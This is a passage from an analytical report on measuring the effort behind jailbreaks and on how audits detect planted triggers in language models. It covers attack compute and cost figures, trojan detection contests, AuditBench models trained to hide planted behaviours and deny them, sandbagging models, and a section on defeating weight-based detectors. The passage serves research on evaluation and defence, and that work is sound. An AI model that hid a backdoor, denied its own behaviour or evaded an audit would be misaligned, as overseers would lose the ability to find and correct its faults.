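| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | ∞ (31%) | ∞ (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Preference training (DPO) | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Reinforcement learning (RLVR) | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

To succeed on half of the requests to the DPO version, the gradient-based attack needed 521.2 TFLOPs, the refinement attack 79.9 and the template-based attack 40.9. An attacker can choose whichever attack needs the least compute, so the model's figure is 40.9. A developer who had tested only the gradient-based attack would have overstated the compute needed by a factor of almost 13. Even 40.9 is only an upper limit, because testing more attacks may reveal one that needs less. Which attack needs the least compute also depends on the success rate the attacker wants. At a threshold of 70%, the template-based attack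 wouldn't get there within ten queries, so the figure would come from the refinement attack.

All of these attacks use very little compute. A modern data-centre GPU running at full speed could perform 40.9 trillion operations in under a second. The figures are safer for comparing attacks than for estimating how much compute each one needs. With the paper's average text lengths, the formula gives about 36 TFLOPs for a single template-based step against an 8-billion-parameter model, most of it for the judge, yet the table lists the same attack as reaching 50% on the base model with 9.2 TFLOPs.

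The infinities are easy to misread because they come from censored results, where the search ended before any success and only a minimum for the needed effort is known. Medical trials produce similar data when a patient is still alive at the end of the study. With the refinement attack, 58% of the requests to the SFT version ended this way, so a more accurate entry for C@0.5 would be "more than ten queries' worth of computation". Further queries might have succeeded. The template-based attack only just reached 50% on the same version, with a margin of two percentage points either way. With slightly worse luck, its C@0.5 would have been infinity instead of 52.4, although the model would have been no harder to break.

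The gradient-based attack succeeded on 36% of requests to the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B, yet that version's C@0.5 is infinite. The safety-trained version's C@0.5 is 189.0. Read literally, these two values would wrongly suggest that safety training made an unbreakable model breakable.

The shape of the curve can help show whether more queries would raise the success rate to 50%. When the researchers transferred attacks from one model to another, success rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%. A flat curve is some evidence that more queries of the same kind won't reach 50%, whereas a curve that is still climbing at the tenth query is evidence that they will. Ehghaghi and colleagues go further and write that the transferred attack fails to reach 50% whatever the budget, but ten queries can't establish that. They acknowledge that attacks designed around a particular defence would probably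 lower their estimates.

### The average cost of a success

A simpler summary divides what the searcher spent by what the searcher got:

cost per success = average budget per target / success rate.

If a team spends 5 hours on each of 20 models and breaks 4 of them, its success rate is 0.2 and it spends an average of 25 hours per success (100 hours divided by 4 successes).

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) use this measure to evaluate a defence that makes a model assess the user's intent before each reply. In one test on Qwen3-8B, an attacker had up to ten attempts at each request. The defence cut the attacker's success rate from 95.8% to 16.7% and raised the number of attempts per success from about 3.5 to about 55. The average number of attempts per request understates this change. It rose less than threefold, from 3.4 to 9.2, because the attack failed on most requests and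 each failure apparently counts as only ten attempts.

The measure becomes unstable when successes are rare. For one attack on another model, Miah and colleagues report that the defence made a success take 122 times as much effort. The attack had worked on two of 120 requests (1.7%). One more success would have cut the ratio to about 81, and one fewer would have doubled it. The unit of effort also varies by attack and can be a turn of conversation, a separate attempt or a round of search. Two of the attacks always complete all three attempts at a request, even if the first one works, so the measure includes effort that a real attacker would save.

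An average can also hide the fact that a few targets took most of the effort. Suppose a team tests ten models. Nine break after one hour each, and the team spends 91 hours on the tenth before giving up. The average budget is 10 hours and the success rate is 0.9, so the average effort per success is 11.1 hours. A reader of that figure would greatly overestimate how long nine of the ten models lasted. A developer could also improve the figure by adding one very tough model to the test. Effort varies in real tests too. In the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, the effort needed for 50% success under the template-based attack varied about fivefold between categories of harm, and requests about cybercrime were among those that needed the least. Listing the effort spent on each target, with the failures marked as censored, would avoid the problem.

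The formula gives no value for the invented audit. The team spent 40 hours and found nothing, so the number of hours per success is 40 divided by zero. The team can report only that, if a trigger exists, its searchers would have needed more than 40 hours to find it in this audit.

### Discovery and reuse

All these figures concern the first success. Littlewood and colleagues noted that breaches can come in clusters, because some weaknesses take little effort to exploit again after the first breach. They restricted their measure to the first breach through each weakness. Jailbreaks are often like this. Finding one may take weeks, but once it is public, other users only have to copy it.

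If discovery costs D, each use costs r and n people share the result, the cost per user is D/n + r. With invented figures of $50,000 for discovery, $1 per use and 1,000 users, that is $51 each. In practice, later users seldom help pay for discovery, so they pay only $1. Saying that the jailbreak "costs $50,000" is then badly misleading for 999 of the 1,000 users, because only the first paid for discovery. How long the low price lasts depends on the developer, who can change a hosted product after a jailbreak becomes public but can't recall copies of published weights.

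The student experiment mixed the effort of discovering new weaknesses with the effort of reusing known methods. About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students seem to have known before they started, and several relied on public programs, so the students' hours mostly measured reuse. A developer would have been far too pessimistic about security if they had taken those hours as the time needed to discover a new weakness, and far too optimistic if they had assumed that an ordinary intruder would need the months a researcher spent on discovery.

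Attacks prepared on another model fall somewhere in between. Ehghaghi and colleagues say that using them takes only a fraction of the original computation. The size of that fraction is unclear because they name one practice model when describing their method and a much smaller one when reporting their results.

Counting only the operations used in an attack can understate the effort behind it. Suppose someone spends a year computing a table that lists a working jailbreak for every common request. Looking up an entry then takes almost no operations, so a count that starts when the attacker turns to the target leaves out the year of work. Hidden triggers are an extreme case. For any model with a trigger, there is a very short program that sets it off by sending the trigger. Measured by operations alone, every such model is trivial to attack, including one whose trigger nobody could ever find.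 A statement of effort should therefore include the work needed to obtain that program and say what the searcher had at the start.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts has worked is

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is the constant-hazard assumption again, with attempts in place of hours. The early points on a success curve give an estimate of p, and the later points show whether the assumption holds. The table applies this check to two results from Miah and colleagues and to the red-teaming agent from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform*.

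| Case | Early success rate | Prediction from a constant chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the defence | 5.8% after 3 attempts | 18% after 10 | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without it | 67.5% after 3 attempts | 98% after 10 | 90.8% |
| Agent attacking a simulated business | About 37% after 1 round | 75% after 3 | Over 85% |

The defended Qwen3-8B came close to the prediction. On the undefended Llama model, success grew more slowly than a constant chance implies, probably because requests differ in difficulty and attacks succeed on the easy ones first, leaving the hard ones. *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, by Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen, applies a similar idea to a security component that may contain a Trojan horse with an unknown trigger. It models the component's lifetime as a mixture of two exponential distributions, one for clean components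 and one for tampered ones, which tend to fail early. Each type has a constant hazard, but the hazard of the mixture falls over time because the tampered components tend to drop out first, leaving mostly clean ones.

The agent did better than predicted, most likely because it learned from the feedback it received after each round. So both effects that Littlewood and colleagues expected in 1993 seem to occur in language models, and the balance between them depends on the searcher and the targets.

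This matters most when someone extrapolates. Each attempt on the defended Qwen3-8B succeeded about 2% of the time. If that chance stayed the same, 100 attempts would succeed on more than 85% of requests, so the 16.7% success rate after ten attempts is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported success on 89% of requests to GPT-4o after 10,000 attempts at each, and the success rate kept rising as the number of attempts grew by several orders of magnitude. The recent experiments by Ehghaghi and by Miah that report success under repeated attempts stop at ten, so a developer who relies on them has to guess the success rate beyond that.

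For a hidden trigger, the curve may stay at zero. In a jailbreak search, almost any serious attempt has some chance of working. But if the program in search B never puts the right three words together, none of its prompts can work, and 2 billion prompts would find nothing, just as 2 million did. A model with no trigger would give the same flat line, so the team needs planted triggers to interpret it.

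## Testing the search on planted triggers

A team can check whether a search that finds nothing is informative by running the same search on models with planted triggers. If the team finds x of n planted triggers, x/n estimates the probability of detecting triggers of that kind with the same searcher, method and budget. Extra effort makes an empty result stronger evidence only if it raises this probability.

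### Error seeding

Software testers have used the idea since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known errors in a program before testing it. Suppose the testers find s of the S planted errors, along with n errors that the programmers made by accident. The estimated total number of accidental errors is then

N ≈ n · S/s.

In a hypothetical example, testers who find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 accidental ones would estimate that there are 40 accidental errors in all, with ten still to find. The method's weak point is its assumption that planted and accidental errors are equally easy to find, because people who invent errors may well invent simple ones.

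When the testers find no accidental errors, n is zero and the formula gives an estimate of zero, whether they found 19 of the 20 planted errors or only one. The formula is therefore useless for such a search, but the fraction of planted errors found, s/S, is still worth keeping.

### How to run the test

The team first chooses the kinds of trigger it is worried about, since the result will cover only those. A trigger can be a fixed phrase, a meaning that users can express in many ways, or a combination of conditions. Each kind needs several designs. Khilar, for example, used 14 models to test a method for reading triggers from a model's weights, but the models contained only six trigger designs because he trained each design two or three times from different random starting points. When he made the triggers harder to find on one of the architectures, the method kept missing the same design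 in both models trained with it, so the 14 models provide less evidence than 14 designs would.

Next, the team plants the triggers and checks that they work. Khilar excluded one model because it had lost its trigger during later training. Without this check, a team could count a trigger as missed when the model no longer had it.

The people who plant the triggers should not take part in the search or talk to the searchers. They should mix the triggered models with clean ones and, if possible, the suspect model, all without labels. Searchers who know that a model contains a trigger have a reason to keep looking that they lack with the suspect model. The searchers should be told their results only after they have searched the last model, or they will learn from the early results what to look for in the rest.

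Every model gets the same budget as the real search. The team records the time to discovery for each model and marks failures as censored. The team uses the clean models to measure how often searchers raise false alarms. Without them, a searcher who claimed to find a trigger in every model would appear to have a perfect record. An early version of Khilar's method flagged two of six clean models. After he corrected for differences in how much training had changed each model, it flagged none and still detected all the planted triggers.

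### The trojan detection contests

Researchers also call planted triggers trojans, and participants in two public contests in 2023 and 2024 tried to find them in language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 contest. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into a single model. Each of 100 target texts had ten triggers that made the model produce it. Participants received the weights, all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. Their methods could run for at most two days on one data-centre GPU, or the equivalent.

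The organisers measured how closely the participants' triggers matched the wording of the planted ones and how well they produced the target texts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best method scored 0.987 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for matching the triggers. Random guesses scored 0.14 for matching, because short texts share some words by chance. The method's proposed triggers were therefore barely closer to the planted ones than random text was.

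The participants had found other inputs with the same effect. Whether such an input counts as a success depends on the purpose of the audit. A developer trying to prevent a harmful output will care about any input that produces it, but an auditor checking whether somebody tampered with the model learns little from it. The organisers of a test with planted triggers should decide whether to count these inputs before the search begins. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes another contest, on code-writing models, that also scored similarity and effect separately.

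The 2024 contest produced better results under easier conditions. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) planted a different trigger in each of five models with 7 billion parameters. Adding the trigger to a request made the model answer harmful questions it would normally refuse. Participants knew that every model had a trigger, knew what it did, and had a separate model to score how harmful the answers were. A month before the deadline, the organisers also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

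Twelve teams submitted valid entries. One participant recovered one trigger exactly and a second except for its final exclamation mark. On a scale where no trigger scores 0% and the planted triggers score 100%, the organisers' results put the effect of the best team's triggers at 91%, the second team's at 84% and the third's at 65%, while the last team's had no effect. The teams had the same models and rules, so a detection probability measured with one team would have been badly wrong for another.

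The two best teams also compared the five models with each other, which for four of the models let them cut the list of possible tokens from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several otherwise identical models with different triggers. A team that tests its search on a batch of similar models could create the same shortcut by accident and overestimate the probability that the real search would detect a trigger.

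Deciding whether a model has a trigger is easier than recovering the trigger, but detectors have struggled with this too. TrojAI, a US government research programme, ran test rounds in which detectors had to separate poisoned models from clean ones. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the detectors in the October 2024 language-model round scored below 0.6 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The report still calls detecting poisoning in large language models a challenging problem.

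### Auditing games and benchmarks

Participants in the contests knew what the planted trigger would do. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game, in which teams don't have that information. Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench*. The model had learned to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it during training.

With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval around the three-in-four success rate runs from about 30% to 95%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result shows how teams differ on one hidden objective and gives very little evidence about other objectives. Taylor and colleagues ran another game in 2025 with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and the auditors could not identify these models from inputs and outputs alone. Games with human auditors are hard to repeat because they need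 available experts, who can't play again once they know the answer.

*AuditBench* therefore replaces the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, and each behaviour is installed in four ways. The researchers trained each model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, while others appear only in a particular context. In each run, the agent writes 25,000 tokens of its own and then submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any guess is right. Each combination of model and tools gets 16 runs.

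| Models | Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | Chat only | 35.5% |
| All 56 | Chat plus the best added tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest training recipe | Average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest training recipe | Average over tools | 22.2% |
| Easiest training recipe | Chat plus the best added tool | 86.6% |

The same agent with the same token budget thus had success rates between 22% and 87%, depending on how the researchers planted the behaviour and which tool they added. The rates for single behaviours vary even more. With chat alone, the agent identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries of conversations from the automated auditor Petri, it identified the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in only 37. It apparently did worse on animal welfare because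 it relied on the summaries and explored less.

One of the 14 behaviours is close to a hidden trigger in the usual sense. The model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting, because it almost never thought of that context by itself. A tool that samples the model's predictions of what users will say suggested the context, and with this tool the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

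These figures only approximate the detection probabilities an auditor needs. All 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent is told to identify it, so the benchmark does not measure the rate of false alarms. A run can also succeed with only one correct guess out of ten, and somebody would have to check all ten. Each tool setting covers 896 runs but only 14 behaviours, so the results are less certain for other behaviours than the number of runs suggests.

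### How the kind of trigger matters

A search method can be good at finding one kind of trigger and nearly useless for another. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) presents a scanner that needs no information about the trigger or the behaviour. It lets the suspect model generate text freely, since the model may reproduce fragments of the text used to plant the trigger, and then tests possible triggers drawn from that output. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models in the published results, with no false alarms.

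Haselhorst and colleagues tested the first step of this scanner on a model of their own. When a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, whatever the wording, the model abandons the user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort. They drew 512 free generations of 30 tokens and had another language model label them. Only one was related to the planted behaviour. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the behaviour because it expressed no obsession.

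With one hit in 512, the true rate is probably between 0.03% and 1.1%. A larger sample would produce more hits, but an auditor would still have to recognise an innocent question about a children's book as a clue. Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked the 512 texts by how strangely the model processed them internally, and the question came second, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic. They suggest combining the two methods. Their test shows that a detection rate measured on memorised phrases may not hold for a trigger the model has learned as a meaning. It doesn't refute the published result of 36 out of 41, because it covers a single trigger and leaves out the scanner's later steps.

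Their own method compares the suspect model's internal signals with those of a second model they trained to imitate it on ordinary prompts. A large difference suggests the suspect model is doing something unusual. The next table shows how many standard deviations three triggers scored above ordinary prompts. The last column matters more to an auditor, because an auditor doesn't have the trigger and has to notice something near it.

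| Trigger | Kind | The trigger itself | Related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Meaning | 204 | About 6, for prompts about Harry Potter |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | Combination | 7 | About 3, for prompts close to either half |
| Meaningless suffix from the 2024 contest | Fixed phrase | 65 | About 6, for harmful requests |

The Harry Potter prompts lead an auditor almost straight to the trigger. The trigger that combines two conditions is harder to find. Prompts close to each condition stood out separately, which is encouraging, but their scores were only about 3. Haselhorst and colleagues used a pool of 518 groups of prompts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce at least one score that high in such a pool about half of the time. An auditor would have to follow up several false leads and then think of combining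 the right two conditions.

If the trigger were the fixed phrase, the auditor would learn that the model handles harmful requests strangely, but nothing about the phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to find an arbitrary memorised string from ordinary prompts. A team should therefore record separately whether its searchers noticed that something was wrong, described the behaviour or recovered the trigger. It should also report a detection probability for each kind of trigger, because an overall average depends mostly on how many of each kind the team planted.

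### How access to the weights changes the cost

Fixed phrases are hard to find by testing inputs but can be easy to find in the weights. Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean versions, without running the suspect model. It looks for a token that the suspect became unusually sensitive to during training. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top candidate was part of the planted phrase. Khilar had set the method's rules in writing before applying them to these models, although some of the trigger designs had influenced the choice of which layers to read.

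The budgets of the searches for planted triggers are only roughly comparable, because they used different models and aimed at different outcomes.

| Search | What the searcher had | Budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 contest | Weights and target texts | Up to 2 GPU-days | Wording barely closer than random guesses |
| Free sampling by Haselhorst and colleagues | The running model | 512 short generations | One related text, no trigger |
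| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | The running model and its internal signals | 510 ways of sampling per model | 36 of 41 models detected |
| Khilar | Weights, the original model and clean versions | Under 15 minutes of preparation on one GPU, reusable | Part of the phrase in 14 of 14 |

The 15 minutes don't include training the clean versions, and the search finds only one token, so an auditor still has to work out the rest of the phrase. Even so, it takes very little time compared with guessing four-token phrases at random. A team that worries about fixed phrases and has the weights of both the suspect model and the original would therefore find it hard to defend a search that used only prompts and found nothing.

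*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also reports strong results with full access to the weights. Its method detected at least 98.3% of the planted triggers across 15 language models. But the method looks for trigger words in a list of 7,000, so this rate presumably doesn't extend to triggers made of anything else.

Khilar tested only small models, of well under a billion parameters, on an artificial task. He cites other work in which detection from weights was perfect for models with 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, again on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. He also acted as an attacker who knows the method. One approach reduced the method's success to 0 of 16 models. Another reduced it from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at every setting he tried, while the triggers kept working perfectly. A detection probability measured on ordinary planted triggers is therefore of little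 use against such an attacker. A test covers that case only if whoever plants the triggers knows the search method and tries to defeat it.

### Do planted triggers resemble unplanned ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that nobody knows whether a search that finds planted triggers would also find dispositions that arose by accident in ordinary training. Error seeding faced the same objection.

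Planted triggers are probably easier to find than behaviours that arise by accident. Researchers usually install them by briefly training the model on a single behaviour. *AuditBench* cites evidence that such training changes a small part of the model's internal signals in a way that people can interpret, and warns that a behaviour which emerged more diffusely might be harder to audit. Researchers can also compare the model with a clean version from before the planting, whereas a developer may have no version from before an accidental disposition began to form.

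Haselhorst and colleagues have some evidence that planted behaviours are easier to detect. Their clearest results came from models they had trained themselves. They also tested two published Chinese models for censorship of political topics, which no researcher had planted for the test. In one model, sensitive prompts stood out by 5 standard deviations, less than any of the eight planted triggers. In the other, they stood out by less than 1, which an auditor would have overlooked. But censorship may leave a weaker signal than a trigger regardless of how it got there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting.

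Planted triggers can also be harder to find than accidental ones. *AuditBench* trained its models to deny what they had learned, because models that confess are too easy to audit. A model with an accidental disposition may not have had such training. Researchers also often add counterexamples to keep a planted trigger narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without counterexamples showed its loyalty in 22% of conversations where the condition was absent, compared with 1.5% for the normal version. Nobody writes counterexamples for a disposition they don't know about, so accidental triggers may be broader and easier to find by chance. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes fits this pattern, since many different mentions of the sea could trigger it.

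*AuditBench* provides the strongest evidence for caution. It found the same 14 behaviours more than twice as easy to identify under one training recipe as under another. If two deliberate recipes can differ that much, there is little basis for assuming accidental dispositions will be as easy to identify as behaviours trained with either recipe.

Tests on planted triggers are still useful if accidental dispositions are harder to find than planted ones. A search that finds only one planted trigger in ten would then find an even smaller share of accidental dispositions, so the team can drop any claim based on that search. A high score, such as nine in ten, is harder to interpret because the planted triggers may have been easy to find.

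A team can reduce the doubt by planting triggers in several ways and reporting the lowest success rate alongside the average. It can train some models on data that produce a conditional behaviour as a side effect, as the fish recipes did, so that nobody on the team chooses the trigger. It can also run the search on an old model whose accidental faults came to light later, using searchers who haven't heard of them. This test comes closest to the real task, but it covers only faults that somebody eventually found. Whichever tests it runs, the team should report the detection probability as a rate for planted triggers and state the assumption needed to apply that rate to other triggers.

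### Six out of ten

In the invented audit, the team that ran search B tests its search this way after finding nothing in the suspect model. Colleagues who take no part in the search train ten copies of the earlier clean version to switch language in response to a trigger, then mix them with five untouched copies. The same four specialists search each model for 40 hours in total, with the same program and access as before, and learn their results only at the end.

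| Kind of trigger | Planted | Found | Hours to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 4 | 4 | 3, 5, 9 and 14 |
| Fixed phrase | 3 | 1 | 31 |
| Combination of conditions | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| None (clean models) | 5 | 0 false alarms | – |

The specialists found six of the ten, so the estimated detection probability is 60%. With only ten triggers, this is a rough figure. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of

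(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.6, n is 10 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The search might find fewer than a third of such triggers or more than four-fifths of them. If the team had found 60 of 100, the interval would have narrowed to between 50% and 69%, but those searches would have taken 4,000 hours.

The 60% also depends on the mix of trigger types. The specialists found all four triggers based on meaning, but only two of the other six. If the developer is mainly worried about fixed phrases, the relevant result is one trigger found out of three, and the interval of 6% to 79% is so wide that this tells the developer almost nothing. The absence of false alarms is similarly weak evidence, because with five clean models it is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 43%.

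A shorter search would have found fewer triggers. In 20 hours the specialists would have found four, and the last one they found took 31 hours. The search ended at 40 hours with four triggers still undiscovered, so the test does not show whether another ten hours would have been enough to find them.

The test may well overstate the specialists' detection probability in the original search. They had never looked for hidden triggers before the audit, but they had at least 40 hours of practice by the time they started on the planted ones. Placing the suspect model at a random point among the other models would have avoided this problem and kept the specialists from knowing which search was real.

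Testing the search cost far more than the search itself. At the earlier figure of $8,100 per 40-hour search, searching the fifteen test models cost $121,500, not counting the work of planting the triggers. A team that can't afford this could use AI agents as its searchers, as *AuditBench* does, as long as the same agents also carry out the real search. The two employees in search A never tested their search, so we don't have a measured probability that their 40 hours would have found a trigger.

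## Turning an empty search into a bound

When a search finds nothing, readers usually want to know how common working attacks could still be, or how likely it is that the model has a trigger. If the searcher chose the attempts at random, they can use the number of failures to set an upper limit on how common working attacks are. To estimate how likely a trigger is, they also need the probability that the search would have found one if it existed, and a judgement, made before the search, of how likely a trigger was.

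### The rule of three

Suppose a searcher draws attacks at random from a large pool and a share p of the pool works. Each draw fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is the share at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

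p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n trials all fail, the true share of successes is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That bound is about 1% after 300 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. The approximation is poor for very small samples. With ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%, but with 30 failures the two differ by only half a percentage point. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

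The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true share were above 3/n, a search of this size would find nothing less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the share is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the searcher had reason to believe beforehand. The bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes twice as many draws, and it never reaches zero.

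### What independent draws demand

The rule requires a pool defined before the search, a fixed chance of drawing each member, and draws that don't depend on earlier results. The bound holds even if the pool is full of near-copies, because it limits the share of the whole pool, copies included, in which the behaviour appears.

Both searches in the invented audit break these conditions. In search A, the two employees completed 700 prompts, which would give a bound of 3/700, or about 0.4%. But they wrote the prompts themselves, so there is no pool of prompts to which the 0.4% could apply. Search B completed 2 million prompts, which would give a bound of 1.5 in a million, but its program chose new prompts based on earlier results.

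People's attempts are not independent in practice. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that about 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models in a public red-teaming competition in November 2026, and 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill probably explain much of the gap. A thousand failures by one unsuccessful participant would therefore be weak evidence of what a successful one could do.

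Even a valid bound may be useless for ruling out a hidden trigger, because the rule of three limits how common successful inputs are in the pool but can't show that there are none. A trigger as rare as Khilar's four-token phrase is compatible with a bound of 1.5 in a million, and with any bound that a feasible number of random prompts could produce.

### FAR.AI's random search

Jailbreaks suit the rule better, since many different inputs often work. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, is a rare red-teaming study that used random draws and derived a bound from them. The researchers collected 67 known techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, or variants. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand. None of the variants adapts to the model's replies.

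The researchers tested the variants on flagship models from four companies, using 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testing every combination would have taken more than 2 million trials, so they worked in three stages and treated each combination of variant, model and domain separately.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
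|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A variant that passed the third stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Random variants (1,000) | Expert variants (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three puts the share of universal jailbreaks in the random pool below 0.3%. The draws nearly meet the rule's conditions. FAR.AI spread them evenly over 23 core strategies instead of drawing from the whole pool at once, which doesn't weaken the bound as long as the pool gives each strategy equal weight. But each strategy had only about 43 draws, so the bound for any single strategy is about 7%, and one of them could work fairly often without a single success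 in the test.

The eight requests per domain in the first stage are a bigger concern because they were the same for every variant. If they were unusually hard for one model, they could have eliminated many good variants together, and the 1,000 results would then contain less information than 1,000 separate tests.

### From a share to a price

FAR.AI converts these results into the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak. Its hypothetical attacker takes variants in random order and tries each on eight requests. If a variant works on at least half, the attacker tests it on 103, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. The attacker stops at the first variant that passes. In simplified form,

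cost = price per request × requests per variant × variants per success × redundancy.

The number of variants per success is n divided by the expected number of passing variants in the sample. The redundancy factor raises the required effort when the successful variants are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea are less useful to an attacker than ten different ideas.

By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no jailbreaks for either model. FAR.AI's headline figures of $58 and $278 come from a simpler calculation, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24, while the detailed measure gives $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the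 eight-request screen.

When a search finds nothing, the expected number of passing variants is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite, so FAR.AI replaces the expected number with 3.0, the constant from the rule of three. The number of variants per success is then 1,000/3.0, or about 334, and the leaderboard lists the cost as ">$14.2k".

All 12 combinations of model and domain in which the search found nothing have this same ceiling. The figure of 334 should be the same for all of them, since every model faced the same 1,000 variants. But the price per request depends on each company's charges and the length of the replies, so it would be surprising if four companies' models cost the same. FAR.AI does not explain why the ceilings match.

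The ceiling is also odd in that screening barely changes it. Screening cut the cost of finding jailbreaks by a factor of about 5 to 11 where the search found any, but where it found none, the ceiling is $14.2k with or without the screen. The ceiling hardly changes even when the screen grows from one request to 30, which should cost an attacker almost 30 times as much if nearly all their variants fail the screen.

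One possible explanation is that the calculation charges nearly every variant for the full 103 requests, at a common price of about 41 cents each:

334 × 103 × $0.41 ≈ $14,100.

An attacker who dropped failing variants after eight requests would then pay closer to $1,100. This explanation is a guess from the published numbers, and FAR.AI may have had a good reason for its choice. Until the calculation is clear, the count of 334 variants is safer to quote than the published dollar figure.

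The claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" comes partly from mixing two measures, because it compares the simple average of $58 with a ceiling from the detailed measure. On the detailed measure alone, the median cost for Grok 4.5 is $164 and the gap is about 87-fold. By either measure, Grok 4.5 is still far easier to break than the two models in which the search found nothing.

### What an attacker might actually spend

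According to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14.2k if a universal jailbreak exists. That wording is too strong even if the dollar figure is right, because the figure is based on 334 variants, an average over many attackers, and a lucky attacker would need fewer. If 0.3% of variants work, the formula for repeated attempts gives an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding within 334 variants. Half of all attackers would succeed within about 231 variants, at a cost of roughly $9,800, and one in 20 would need no more than 17, or about $730. A developer worried about a single determined attacker can use the average as a guide. If a thousand people might try, the developer should expect about 50 of them to succeed for $730 or less. The true share of working variants may be far below 0.3%, or zero, in which case all these costs would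 be higher.

Of FAR.AI's two shorter texts, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* weakens the claim by keeping the condition "if one exists" and adding that the attacker would have to search in the same way. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), strengthens it by putting the cost "above $14,200 and rising" and omitting the confidence level. Someone who read only the press release could easily mistake an estimate about random search for a minimum price.

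A bound from random search doesn't apply to experts, because they don't choose variants at random. The expert's variants succeeded about 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the same ratios held for a model where 0.3% of random variants work, an expert would need between 13 and 27 variants on average to find one that works, instead of 334.

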